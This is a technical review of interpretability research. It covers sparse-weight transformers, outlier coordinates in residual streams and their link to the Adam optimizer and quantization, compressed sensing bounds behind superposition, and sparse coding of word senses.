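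Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that even an uncompetitive model without superposition would be valuable for studying ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues began to use their models this way by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and used the maps to apply that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in their only other test, which involved colons at the ends of lines.

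Gao and colleagues chose their tasks in advance and studied the three circuits that looked simplest. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead sampled single nonzero weights from the MLP layers. They set each weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters. One rule, for a model trained on children's stories, picks out words about speaking, such as "called" and "shouted".

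A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only elsewhere recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens and keep working on new text. By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models were interpretable, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model.

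Those two models learned from different data, so a fairer comparison is between two story models with the same architecture. The share was 9.6% in the sparse one and 1.5% in the ordinary one. Among the weights with the largest effect on the loss, about a quarter passed in the sparse models. The rules describe when a weight matters, not what it does, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim left at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model without a working rule.

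## Does the residual stream really lack a privileged basis?

Most attempts to make neurons interpretable focused on MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues argued in 2021 that the residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary, because one can rotate the stream without changing the model's outputs.

If nothing in the architecture favors the axes, features in a trained model should point in random directions. A feature pointing in a random direction in d dimensions has about 1/√d of its strength on each coordinate, or 3% in a stream with 1,280 dimensions. No coordinate should stand out, and a random rotation should leave the statistics of the activations unchanged. Two groups had already published results that seemed to conflict with these predictions.

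### A few very large coordinates

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, May 2021) reported that two of the 768 coordinates in each layer's output in BERT-base, numbers 308 and 381, had unusually large LayerNorm scales and shifts in most layers. BERT-base is a Google model that fills in masked words. Setting the scales and shifts for these two coordinates to zero throughout the model changed only 48 parameters but raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while doing the same for two random coordinates raised it only to 2.31. In a large version of GPT-2, disabling the most influential coordinate raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six multiplied the perplexity by more than 300.

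Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found coordinates with unusually large values while measuring how similar a model's vectors for different words are. In the last layer of the language model XLNet, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. In GPT-2's last layer, three coordinates accounted for most of the variation in cosine similarity. Similarities computed from the other 765 coordinates explained only 23% of the variance in the original similarities. The large values depended strongly on whether a token was a period or came first in the text.

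Timkey and van Schijndel also found that zeroing the dominant coordinates in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the predictions. This is compatible with the damage Kovaleva and colleagues measured, because they zeroed the coordinates in every layer. When they zeroed them only in BERT's last layer, it also made little difference.

BERT and XLNet are weak counterexamples to the 2021 argument because their design already treats the axes differently from other directions. Their LayerNorm acts on the stream itself at the end of each layer, with a separate learned scale for every coordinate. GPT-2 normalizes only the copy of the stream that a layer reads, and the next matrix can absorb the scales, so its large coordinates are harder to explain.

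They also became a practical problem for quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. A simple 8-bit scheme divides the range from zero to the largest absolute value into 127 steps. If the largest value is 3, each step is about 0.024, and 0.2 rounds to about 0.19. If the largest value is 60, each step is about 0.47, and 0.2 rounds to 0.

Dettmers and colleagues (*LLM.int8()*, 2022) traced the failure of 8-bit quantization in large models to outliers up to 20 times larger than the values in other coordinates. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 values of magnitude 6 or more, concentrated in only six coordinates. Setting the outlier coordinates (at most seven) to zero raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, while removing seven random coordinates raised it by 0.1%. They solved the problem by keeping the outlier coordinates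 in 16 bits and everything else in 8.

Researchers studying outliers and researchers studying circuits were slow to connect their work. Timkey and van Schijndel cite Kovaleva and colleagues. Dettmers and colleagues cite both papers, but their review of earlier work on outliers doesn't mention the Anthropic papers. When Elhage, Lasenby and Olah took up the question in March 2023, they credited Dettmers with the observation and didn't name either of the 2021 papers on outliers.

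### Kurtosis as a test

Dettmers and colleagues had studied how the outliers affect quantization, and Elhage and colleagues asked why the outliers lie along the axes. They could study this in a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value on at least one token in a test batch of about 131,000.

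A count like this depends on the threshold, so they also used the kurtosis of each activation vector, treating its entries as a sample of numbers:

kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ / (average of (x − mean)²)²

Suppose a vector has 100 entries, of which 49 are 1, 49 are −1, one is 10 and one is −10. Its mean is 0. The average square is (98 + 200)/100 = 2.98, and the average fourth power is (98 + 20,000)/100 = 200.98. The kurtosis is 200.98/2.98², or about 22.6. A random rotation spreads the two large entries over all 100 coordinates, which brings the kurtosis down to about 3.

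A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A random direction can be generated by drawing each entry from a Gaussian and rescaling the vector. If each feature has a random direction, an activation vector is a sum of such vectors, so its entries should look Gaussian too. An average kurtosis above 3 over many tokens is therefore a sign of a privileged basis. A kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule out a privileged basis, because features with Gaussian strengths would give the same value even if each feature lay along a single axis.

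The kurtosis of the model's residual stream activations was far above 3. It fell to almost exactly 3 when Elhage and colleagues applied a fixed random rotation to the activations.

### LayerNorm and rounding errors

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the outliers, because subtracting the mean singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1) and the learned scales act on each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues trained a model without the subtraction and with a single learned scale for the whole vector, which makes the operation the same in every rotated basis. The model performed as well as before, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

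Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had proposed another possible cause, the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding a small number to a much larger one loses digits, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features on separate coordinates. With the new normalization, rotating the residual stream should not affect the model's performance. Elhage and colleagues tested this by taking a trained model and rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. The change in loss was tiny relative to the total of about 3.02 nats, and smaller than the differences between training runs with different random seeds.

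Rounding might still matter during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in:

- In the shared-rotation model, every layer applies the same rotation when it reads from the stream and reverses it when it writes. The layers all work in one basis, and the stream carries their results in another.
- In the independent-rotations model, every read and every write has its own random rotation, so the layers have no basis in common.

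Both models reached about the same loss as the original, and the kurtosis of their streams was almost exactly 3. Transformers therefore don't need these outliers along the stream's axes to perform well. In the shared-rotation model, however, rotating the activations into the layers' own basis brought back tails about as heavy as the original model's.

This experiment isolates the effect of rounding in the stream. The rotations cancel wherever a layer reads or writes, so without rounding errors, the shared-rotation model would train exactly like the original. If rounding in the stream caused the outliers, they should have appeared on the stream's coordinates, but they followed the coordinates in which the model stores its weights.

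In the independent-rotations model, the vectors that the layers read had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in early layers. Elhage and colleagues inferred that one layer alone has a small effect, and that large outliers develop when all the layers work on the same axes. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, was the strongest remaining operation that depended on those axes. They tentatively concluded that it caused the outliers, but acknowledged that they might have missed another cause.

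### Why Adam treats the axes differently

The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient from the weights. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size. Weights with small gradients therefore move almost as fast as weights with large ones.

Suppose two weights write to two coordinates of the stream, and their gradient is (1, 2). With a step size of 0.1, SGD changes the weights by (−0.1, −0.2). If we rotate the axes by the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the gradient becomes (2.2, 0.4) and the SGD step becomes (−0.22, −0.04). This is still (−0.1, −0.2) on the original axes, so the choice of axes doesn't affect the update.

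On its first step, Adam divides each gradient component by its own absolute value, leaving only the sign. On the original axes, it changes the weights by (−0.1, −0.1). On the rotated axes, where the gradient is (2.2, 0.4), the step is also (−0.1, −0.1), but converting it back to the original axes gives (0.02, −0.14), so the first weight moves in the opposite direction. Training with Adam therefore depends on the axes even when the set of functions the model can compute does not.

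Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus replaced Adam with another optimizer, which Elhage and colleagues hadn't done, and reported the results in a LessWrong post, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* (2024). They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories with Adam and with SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients and still has no preferred axes. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed at about 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so they chose a small model.

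The result is good evidence that Adam caused the outliers in Caples and Neuhaus's model. They called it conclusive, but the comparison also changed how long the model trained, and a model this small might behave differently from a large one. The asymmetry explains how Adam can treat the axes differently from other directions, but not why a few coordinates become so large. Caples and Neuhaus listed the exact mechanism as an open question.

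### Training without outliers

Experiments with faster optimizers avoid the long training runs of SGD. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, compared Adam with SOAP, which rotates the weights to axes fitted to recent gradients, applies Adam there and rotates the result back. SOAP still rescales each coordinate separately, but not along the model's own axes. In a model with 125 million parameters, replacing Adam with SOAP reduced average kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and slightly improved the predictions. Lowering the learning rate or weakening Adam's rescaling also reduced outliers in many of their experiments.

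He and colleagues also repeated the LayerNorm test with simpler kinds of normalization. Outliers appeared with all of them, and kurtosis was highest with the one that had no learned weights. But when they removed the usual normalization layers and made other changes to keep training stable, the outliers shrank. In a model with 7 billion parameters trained with Adam, kurtosis exceeded 600 with the normalization layers and stayed below 10 without them. Elhage and colleagues had ruled out the axis-dependent parts of LayerNorm as the cause of the outliers, but normalization in general can still make them worse. He and colleagues concluded that extreme outliers come from the interaction between normalization and optimizers like Adam.

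Part of their explanation is an identity about a matrix whose rows are the activation vectors of many inputs and whose columns each hold one coordinate. The squared dot products between all pairs of rows add up to the same total as those between all pairs of columns. This total is large if a layer's vectors for different inputs are nearly alike. The column products fall into two groups, those of each column with itself, which determine the kurtosis, and those between different columns. A rotation moves part of the total from one group to the other without changing the sum.

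In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the highest kurtosis, which peaked at over 1,000, also had the most similar vectors. This doesn't follow from the identity alone, because the products between different coordinates could grow instead. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) proposes that Adam concentrates the total in single coordinates while SOAP spreads it out. It proves that the main contribution to kurtosis growth is, on average, no larger with SOAP than with an optimizer that rescales each coordinate separately. This bound supports the proposed mechanism, but the paper applies it to image compression and doesn't test it on language models.

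*From Attention to Activation* (2024) combines OrthoAdam, a version of Adam that rotates the gradients before rescaling them, with a softmax that lets an attention head's weights sum to less than one. Together, they reduced kurtosis from 170 to 6.9 in a Llama 2-style model with 130 million parameters, with about the same perplexity.

The largest of these experiments also found that the optimizer is not the only cause. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, used Muon, an optimizer that works on whole matrices. If G = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of a gradient matrix, which splits it into two orthogonal matrices and a set of strengths Σ, Muon replaces G with approximately UVᵀ. Rotating the stream by R turns G into RUΣVᵀ and Muon's step into RUVᵀ, which is the old step rotated, so Muon does not privilege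 any axes of the stream.

| Model size | Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | Adam to SGD with momentum | Excess kurtosis | Over 100 | About 0 |
| 125 million | Adam to SOAP | Kurtosis | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| 130 million | OrthoAdam and a modified softmax | Kurtosis | 170 | 6.9 |
| 1.4 billion | Adam to Muon | Excess kurtosis | 1,819 | 361 |
| 1.4 billion | Muon and two changes to the architecture | Excess kurtosis | 1,819 | 0.04 |

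The studies calculated kurtosis in different ways, so only the change within each row is meaningful. Park and colleagues still found large outliers after switching to Muon. They attributed these to the normalization layers, which had a separate scale for each coordinate, and replaced the separate scales with a single one. They kept Adam for the token embeddings to save computation, and added a learned matrix that spreads the embeddings' large values over many coordinates. The outliers disappeared only when Muon, the single scale and the learned matrix were used together.

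This result seems to contradict the finding that outliers remain when the separate scales are gone, but both can be true if either the scales or Adam alone can produce outliers. The scales don't restrict what the model can compute, but training adjusts them one coordinate at a time, so it treats the axes differently from other directions however the optimizer updates the matrices.

Park and colleagues then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. No outliers appeared, and training took about 2% longer. With weights and activations cut to 4 bits, the model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. Training a language model therefore does not inevitably produce outliers, at least at this size.

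### Rotating a finished model

Other researchers let the outliers form during training and rotate them away afterward. Two such methods, described by He and colleagues, are QuaRot and SpinQuant. QuaRot applies random rotations built from Hadamard matrices, whose entries are all 1 or −1 before scaling, while SpinQuant learns its rotations. Both rely on the 2021 invariance argument.

A Hadamard rotation of a four-entry vector adds and subtracts the entries in different combinations, then halves the results. It turns (20, 1, −1, 0) into (10, 9, 11, 10). The vector's length is unchanged, but its largest entry falls from 20 to 11, so each quantization step is almost half as large. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, spreading one dominant coordinate evenly would make the largest entry 64 times smaller.

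These methods are a useful test of whether what the outlier coordinates carry has to lie along an axis. Deleting a few of those coordinates ruins a large model, so they carry something the model depends on. A rotation removes the same outliers but, apart from rounding errors, leaves every prediction unchanged, so the model doesn't depend on that information being aligned with an axis.

But how well a model tolerates quantization is only indirect evidence of whether its basis is privileged. *Advancing Model Refinement* compared models optimized with Adam and Muon and found only small differences in their activations.

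 On one benchmark, according to *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), the Muon model tolerated quantization better despite a slightly higher kurtosis.

### Three meanings of "privileged"

The LessWrong post *Content-Based Privilege in Transformer Residual Streams* points out that researchers don't agree on what "privileged" means for the residual stream. Distinguishing three meanings makes the evidence easier to understand.

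An architecture privileges a basis if no change to the weights can undo a rotation. The neurons of an MLP layer form such a basis. The residual stream of a GPT-style model has none, as the rotated models confirm, so the 2021 claim holds in this sense. It doesn't hold for BERT, which scales each coordinate of the stream separately.

Training privileges a basis if the network could work equally well on other axes, but training produces activations that favor its axes. The residual streams of most models trained with Adam have a privileged basis in this sense, contrary to the 2021 prediction. Which coordinates become outliers still seems to be accidental. Kovaleva and colleagues found that two published copies of BERT-base had outliers at different coordinates and with different signs.

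Neither kind of privilege guarantees that the axes carry interpretable features. MLP neurons are privileged by architecture, yet many are polysemantic. In the residual stream, high kurtosis shows that some large signals tend to align with the axes, but it doesn't show what those signals represent or whether smaller features also align. In the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, the outliers occupied at most about 5% of the coordinates in a typical layer. Caples and Neuhaus mentioned early evidence that features found by sparse autoencoders line up with outlier coordinates, but gave no figures.

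*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) cites the March 2023 paper for the view that there is little reason to expect the stream's features to align with its coordinates. This view fits the March paper's architectural argument better than its measurements, which showed some alignment. It is still a reasonable starting point when searching for features, because nobody has shown that most of the stream's coordinates have a clear meaning. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) proposes a new test of whether activations align with particular axes, and describes the wider question whether single neurons represent single concepts as far from settled.

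Outliers can mislead even researchers who never interpret individual coordinates. Rotating the axes doesn't change cosine similarity, so it doesn't stop a few large signals from dominating the measure. Timkey and van Schijndel corrected for this by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The similarities between word vectors then agreed better with human judgments in almost every layer they tested, including late layers that had seemed to lose information about meaning.

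## What was taken from compressed sensing

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described neurons as communicating in superposition through the residual stream, but that passage doesn't explain how later layers could separate the signals. Compressed sensing deals with the closely related problem of recovering a long list of numbers from a few weighted sums of them when most of the numbers are zero.

### Recovering a vector from too few measurements

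Suppose a vector has 10,000 entries and only one is nonzero. Two measurements are enough to find it. The first is the sum of all entries, and the second is the sum after multiplying each entry by its position. If the third entry is 7, the sums are 7 and 21, and 21/7 = 3 gives the position. If we didn't know that only one entry was nonzero, infinitely many vectors would fit these two sums.

This method is sensitive to small errors. If the 7 is in position 5,000, the sums are 7 and 35,000. An error of 0.001 in the first sum gives 35,000/7.001 ≈ 4,999.3, which points to the wrong entry. Tolerating errors requires more measurements and a different method.

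The standard recovery method is ℓ1 minimization. It picks the vector whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values among all vectors that fit the measurements. For example, if three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation vector (3, 4) could come from the third feature at strength 5, or from the first at strength 3 together with the second at strength 4. The sums are 5 and 7, so the method picks the third feature alone. Here it gives the right answer whenever only one of the three features is active, but it would be wrong if the first two were active together.

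Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, gave a condition under which ℓ1 minimization works. They were studying how to read a message after something has corrupted a few of its entries, which comes down to finding a sparse vector of errors. Let A be the matrix of measurements, with one column for each entry of x. Its restricted isometry constant δₖ is the smallest number for which

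(1 − δₖ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖x‖²

holds for every x with at most k nonzero entries. A matrix has the restricted isometry property if this constant is small, which means that it nearly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse vector. A matrix with more columns than rows can't do this for all vectors, because it turns some of them into zero. In the example with three features, δ₁ is 0 because every direction has length 1, and δ₂ is 0.8, the largest cosine between two of them. But δ₃ is at least 1, because 0.6 times the first direction plus 0.8 times the second minus the third is zero.

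If the restricted isometry constant for 2k nonzero entries is below 1, two different vectors with k nonzero entries never give the same measurements. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, so its measurements can't all be zero. The measurements therefore determine the vector, but this doesn't show how to find it. With 100 nonzero entries out of 10,000, there are more than 10²⁴¹ possible sets of positions to try.

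Candes and Tao proved that ℓ1 minimization finds the vector exactly under a somewhat stricter condition, and that random matrices almost always meet this condition if the vector is sparse enough. For 10,000 entries and 5,000 measurements, their guarantee covers only vectors with up to about two nonzero entries. In their experiments, the method worked with up to about 17% of the entries nonzero, which would be 1,700 in this example.

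### An acknowledged source

Elhage and colleagues themselves credited compressed sensing in the September 2022 text of *Toy Models of Superposition*. The introduction calls superposition "very closely related" to it. The paper then gives compressed sensing and the large number of nearly orthogonal directions as two mathematical reasons to find superposition plausible.

Compressed sensing also influenced the design of the model, which compresses its input with a matrix W and rebuilds it with the transpose, Wᵀ. The researchers explain in a footnote that the columns of W can't be exactly orthonormal, but that they expected W to be "almost orthonormal" in the sense of Candes and Tao.

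A result in the 2004 paper supports this choice. If k features are active, the false signal that Wᵀ produces on any inactive feature is at most δₖ₊₁ times the length of x. For example, four features at strength 1 give x a length of 2, so with δ₅ = 0.1 no inactive feature receives a false signal above 0.2.

An appendix to "Toy Models of Superposition" applies a theorem from compressed sensing to the toy model. In the acknowledgments, Elhage and colleagues thank Alex Dimakis, Piotr Indyk and Dan Yamins for advice on how the results might connect to their fields. Indyk coauthored the theorem. The contributions list credits Nicholas Schiefer and Dawn Drain with clarifying the connection to compressed sensing.

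Olah and colleagues did not refer to compressed sensing when they first explained superposition in *Zoom In*, and the 2021 passage on the residual stream does not refer to it either.

### The theorem in the appendix

The borrowed theorem is a lower bound on the number of measurements. Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues (2011), in *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery*, considered methods that measure a vector x with n entries and return an estimate x̂ with

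‖x − x̂‖₁ ≤ C · min ‖x − x′‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values and the minimum runs over all vectors x′ with at most k nonzero entries. If x itself has at most k nonzero entries, the right side is zero and the estimate must be exact. If x also has some small additional entries, the error may be at most C times their sum. They proved that any method that achieves this for every x needs

m = Ω(k log(n/k))

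measurements, which means at least some constant times k log(n/k). Random matrices were already known to need no more than a larger constant times the same quantity, so only the constant leaves room for improvement.

The proof for a fixed matrix is a packing argument:

1. Collect many vectors with exactly k ones and zeros elsewhere, such that any two differ in at least k places. The logarithm of their number can be as large as a constant times k log(n/k).
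2. Surround each vector with a small ball of slightly altered versions.
3. If the measurements of two balls overlapped, the method would have to return one estimate close to two vectors that are far apart. The measured balls therefore can't overlap.
4. All the measured balls fit inside a larger copy of one of them. In m dimensions it has room for at most (4 + 2C)ᵐ of them, so m must grow with the logarithm of the number of vectors.

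*Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) points out that the bound holds however the method computes its estimate, even with unlimited computing power.

Elhage and colleagues apply the bound by turning the toy model into a sparse recovery method. They keep the k largest entries of the network's output, set the rest to zero, and adjust the kept entries until they reproduce the hidden vector exactly. If the output was already close to the input, this removes the remaining error. The hidden layer would then need at least on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions, where n is the number of entries in the input.

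The theorem assumes that the network reproduces every x with a very small error and that its compressing matrix has the restricted isometry property. Do Ba and colleagues don't require the second assumption, although the appendix includes it when restating their result. This property is also enough to give the bound without a decoder, because a matrix that has it keeps the measurements of the vectors in step 1 well apart, and m dimensions have room for only a limited number of well-separated points.

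The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained often lack the restricted isometry property. If two features have opposite directions and are active at equal strength, their sum in the hidden layer is zero, so δ₂ is at least 1. Opposed pairs were among the most common arrangements in the toy models. δ₂ is also at least 1 if the network doesn't represent a feature, because an input with only that feature active maps to zero.

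The first assumption is also hard to satisfy. The cleanup step can find the right k features only if the error is smaller than the weakest active feature, but the strengths in the toy data can be arbitrarily close to zero. Training also minimizes the average error, so a network may do badly on rare inputs. Elhage and colleagues write that the connection is "not entirely straightforward". The bound is therefore a reasonable guide to how capacity should grow, but it isn't a proven limit for the networks in the paper's experiments.

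### From active features to density

Compressed sensing usually fixes k, the number of nonzero entries. For a fixed k, the bound would allow the number of features n to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions m. If the constant is 1 and ten features are active at a time, about seven more dimensions would be enough to double n.

In the toy model, each feature is instead active with probability p = 1 − S, so about pn are active at once. Putting k = pn into the bound gives

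m = Ω(n · p · log(1/p)).

When a fixed fraction of features is active at once, doubling the number of features also doubles the number active, so representing them takes twice as many dimensions. The number of features that fit is therefore proportional to the number of dimensions, m.

The table shows the bound for 10,000 features, using natural logarithms and a constant of 1.

| Density p | Active features on average | Dimensions, n · p · ln(1/p) | Features per dimension |
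|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 2,303 | 4.3 |
| 1% | 100 | 460 | 22 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 69 | 145 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 9 | 1,086 |

These figures show only the order of magnitude. The formula from Do Ba and colleagues has an explicit constant, and with C = 1 it requires only 91 dimensions at a density of 1% and 16 at 0.1%. A simpler argument gives a higher minimum at this size. Exact recovery of every vector with k nonzero entries requires any 2k columns of the matrix to be linearly independent, so m must be at least 2k, which is 200 at a density of 1% and 20 at 0.1%.

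In information-theoretic terms, the formula's log(1/p) measures how surprising it is to find a given feature active, and pn is the expected number of active features. A layer therefore needs enough dimensions to record which features are active.

For 10,000 dimensions and a density of 1%, the formula allows about 217,000 features, compared with the 72 billion nearly orthogonal directions guaranteed to exist by the coin-tossing argument. If each of those directions had a feature active in 1% of inputs, an average of 720 million features would be active at once.

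Elhage and colleagues called the linear growth good news for anyone hoping to eliminate superposition. They were less pleased that the bound allows many more features per dimension as density falls, and hoped this was an artifact of the proofs. Some compressed sensing methods match the bound up to a constant, so it is not an artifact for compressed sensing in general, but it could still be one for a network that has to read the features in one step.

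The linear growth also depends on new features being as common as the old ones. Starting with 10,000 features at a density of 0.1%, adding another 10,000 of the same kind raises k log(n/k) from 69 dimensions to 138. If each new feature is instead active in only one input in a million, the average number of active features hardly changes, and k log(n/k) rises only to about 76. Language models probably have many features this rare, so the conclusion that capacity is linear may not apply to these models.

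The bound also covers only linear storage. Writing down the k largest entries and their positions takes a number of values proportional to k, without the logarithm, as Do Ba and colleagues point out. Elhage and colleagues discuss a nonlinear scheme that stores two numbers between 0 and 1 in one by rounding the first down and putting the second in the later digits, so that 0.5 and 0.6 become 0.56. They doubt that networks use such schemes much, because they are probably hard to learn, take many neurons to decode, and leave the information in a form that the next layer can't use directly.

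### How the toy model differs

The September 2022 paper lists several differences between the toy model and compressed sensing, the first of which is that the toy model has a weaker decoder. ℓ1 minimization searches through all vectors that fit the measurements, while the toy model uses a single linear map followed by a ReLU. In the earlier example, projecting (3, 4) onto the three feature directions gives 3, 4 and 5, when the correct strengths are 0, 0 and 5. Biases of −3 and −4 would remove the two false signals, but they would also erase the first feature whenever it is active alone at a strength of 3 or less.

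The toy model can compensate for its simple decoder by learning measurement directions that suit it. Compressed sensing typically uses random matrices, or others with suitable properties. If the three features point to the corners of an equilateral triangle and only the third is active, at strength 5, the projections are −2.5, −2.5 and 5. The ReLU turns these into the correct values, 0, 0 and 5. This works only because the features in the toy data are never negative.

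Reading many features in one step still requires extra dimensions. If 100 out of 10,000 features are active at strength 1 and all directions are random, the false signal on an absent feature in 460 dimensions is typically about √(100/460), or 0.47, and about 1,400 of the absent features would have a signal above 0.5. With ten times as many dimensions, only three or four would. Trained directions should do somewhat better than random ones, but a ReLU might not be able to read the features from a layer that matches the compressed sensing bound.

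The two fields also define sparsity differently. At a density of 1%, the number of active features among 10,000 is usually between 80 and 120, so treating that number as fixed makes little difference. The difference between average and worst cases matters more. Do Ba and colleagues found that a number of measurements proportional to k is enough if the small additional entries in their hard examples are random instead of chosen to make recovery difficult. They also proved the full bound for randomly chosen matrices, but had to construct harder inputs. A network that only has to be accurate on typical inputs might therefore not need the extra measurements from the logarithmic factor.

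The goal of compressed sensing is to recover the whole vector, but features in the toy model can differ in importance. The network can drop unimportant features to recover the others more accurately, so n in the bound should probably count only the features it keeps.

### Two kinds of phase change

Compressed sensing also has phase changes. When sparsity is plotted against the ratio of measurements to entries, a sharp boundary separates the region where recovery almost always succeeds from the region where it almost always fails. Candes and Tao's experiments show its rough shape. Recovery worked with up to about 17% nonzero entries when there were half as many measurements as entries, and up to about 34% when there were three quarters as many.

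As sparsity varies, features in the toy model also change abruptly from being ignored to sharing a dimension. Elhage and colleagues called the parallel with compressed sensing "suspicious" and listed a possible connection among their open questions. They noted that the transition in compressed sensing concerns the recovery of the whole vector, while theirs concerns a single feature. The compressed sensing transition is also perfectly sharp only in the limit of many dimensions, and is rapid but not instantaneous in finite cases.

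The toy model's simplest phase change occurs with just two features and one dimension, so it doesn't need the limit of large dimensions. At that phase change, the best choice of weights changes. In compressed sensing, the matrix stays the same on both sides of the boundary and only the success of recovery changes. This suggests that the two phase changes have different causes, at least in small models. They could still be connected in large models, where the best arrangement of features may depend on how many a decoder can recover.

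Chen and colleagues later explained the toy model's jumps during training without using the transition in compressed sensing. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* is closer to compressed sensing in one respect, since it requires accuracy on every sufficiently sparse input, not just on average. The bound Adler and Shavit proved is about computing new features, so it doesn't tighten the estimate of how many features a layer can store.

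### Storing features and using them

Compressed sensing gives good reason to think that a layer could store many more sparse features than it has dimensions. Since random matrices almost always work, a network wouldn't need a rare arrangement of directions. But the theory doesn't show that training produces a suitable matrix or decoder. The toy experiments are evidence that it can, but only for artificial data. The theory also doesn't establish whether a language model's features are sparse enough or whether the model stores them this way. The lower bound doesn't settle either question, because it only limits how many features could fit and would hold equally for a network with no superposition.

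The theory also explains little about computation. A recovery algorithm outputs a list of n numbers, most of them zero. A transformer layer cannot store that list if n is much larger than the number of neurons, so it has to work with the features while they are still compressed, in a single step rather than a long search. The relevant limit is Adler and Shavit's, which applies no matter how few features are active at once.

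## Word senses, sparse coding and older ideas: who was credited, and when

Compressed sensing recovers the strengths of features whose directions are already known. In a trained network the directions are also unknown, so a researcher has to find them from the activation vectors alone. This harder problem is called sparse coding or dictionary learning. By 2016 researchers had applied sparse coding to word embeddings and described what they found as superposition. Elhage and colleagues left this work out when they first explained the idea's origins, but later named it as the earliest example they knew.

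### Several meanings in one vector

A word embedding usually gives each word a single vector, even if the word has several meanings. A tie, for example, can be a piece of clothing or a drawn match. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016, published in a journal in 2018), Arora, Li and colleagues studied where the vector of such a word lies. They created an artificial word with two meanings by replacing every occurrence of two unrelated words with the same new token, then retrained the embedding. The new word's vector was close to a weighted sum of the two original vectors. The weight of the rarer word fell only slowly as that word became rarer, so even an uncommon meaning still affected the vector.

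They then used sparse coding to recover the meanings from the vectors. They searched for about 2,000 directions such that each word's vector is roughly a sum of at most five of them. They called these directions atoms of discourse because each tends to lie near words on a single topic. The vector for "tie" combines one atom near words for other items of clothing with another near words about sports results. There are several times as many atoms as dimensions, so the atoms can't all be at right angles to one another.

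Goh (2016) extended the idea to other kinds of embedding vectors in the essay *Decoding the Thought Vector*. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, applied it to the activations of BERT, where a word's vector changes with its context. Some of the directions they found distinguish the meanings of one word, while others respond to patterns across a sentence or longer passage. The paper's subtitle describes these vectors as a "linear superposition" of such directions.

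Superposition in word embeddings differs from superposition in activations. The embedding of "tie" is the same wherever the word occurs, so it contains the clothing atom even in a football report. In an activation vector, the clothing feature should appear only when the text is about clothes. Sparsity therefore means few senses per word in embeddings and few features per input in activations. Word embeddings also have no privileged basis, so Arora and colleagues had no reason to ask why neurons respond to unrelated things. But mathematically, both kinds of vector are described as the sum of a few directions from a set larger than the number of dimensions.

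### Two accounts of the origin

In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they knew of "two separate origins" of superposition in neural networks. One was the attempt to explain polysemantic neurons, which led to the hypothesis in *Zoom In*. The other was *Superposition of many models into one* (Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues, 2019), which is about storing models rather than features.

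Cheung and colleagues wanted to prevent a network from forgetting one task while it learns another, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Their solution was to keep several models in the same set of weights. In the simplest case, each model is a vector of weights, w₁ or w₂, that turns an input x into one number. Pick a random vector of plus and minus signs for each model, c₁ and c₂, and store

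w = c₁∘w₁ + c₂∘w₂,

where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. To run the first model, multiply the input by c₁ before applying the weights. Every sign in c₁ cancels itself, so the result is

w · (c₁∘x) = w₁ · x + (c₁∘c₂∘w₂) · x.

The first term is the correct output. The second is interference from the other model. Most of it cancels because its signs are random. With 10,000 weights of similar size, the interference is typically about 1% of the largest value that w₂ · x could have for an input of the same length.

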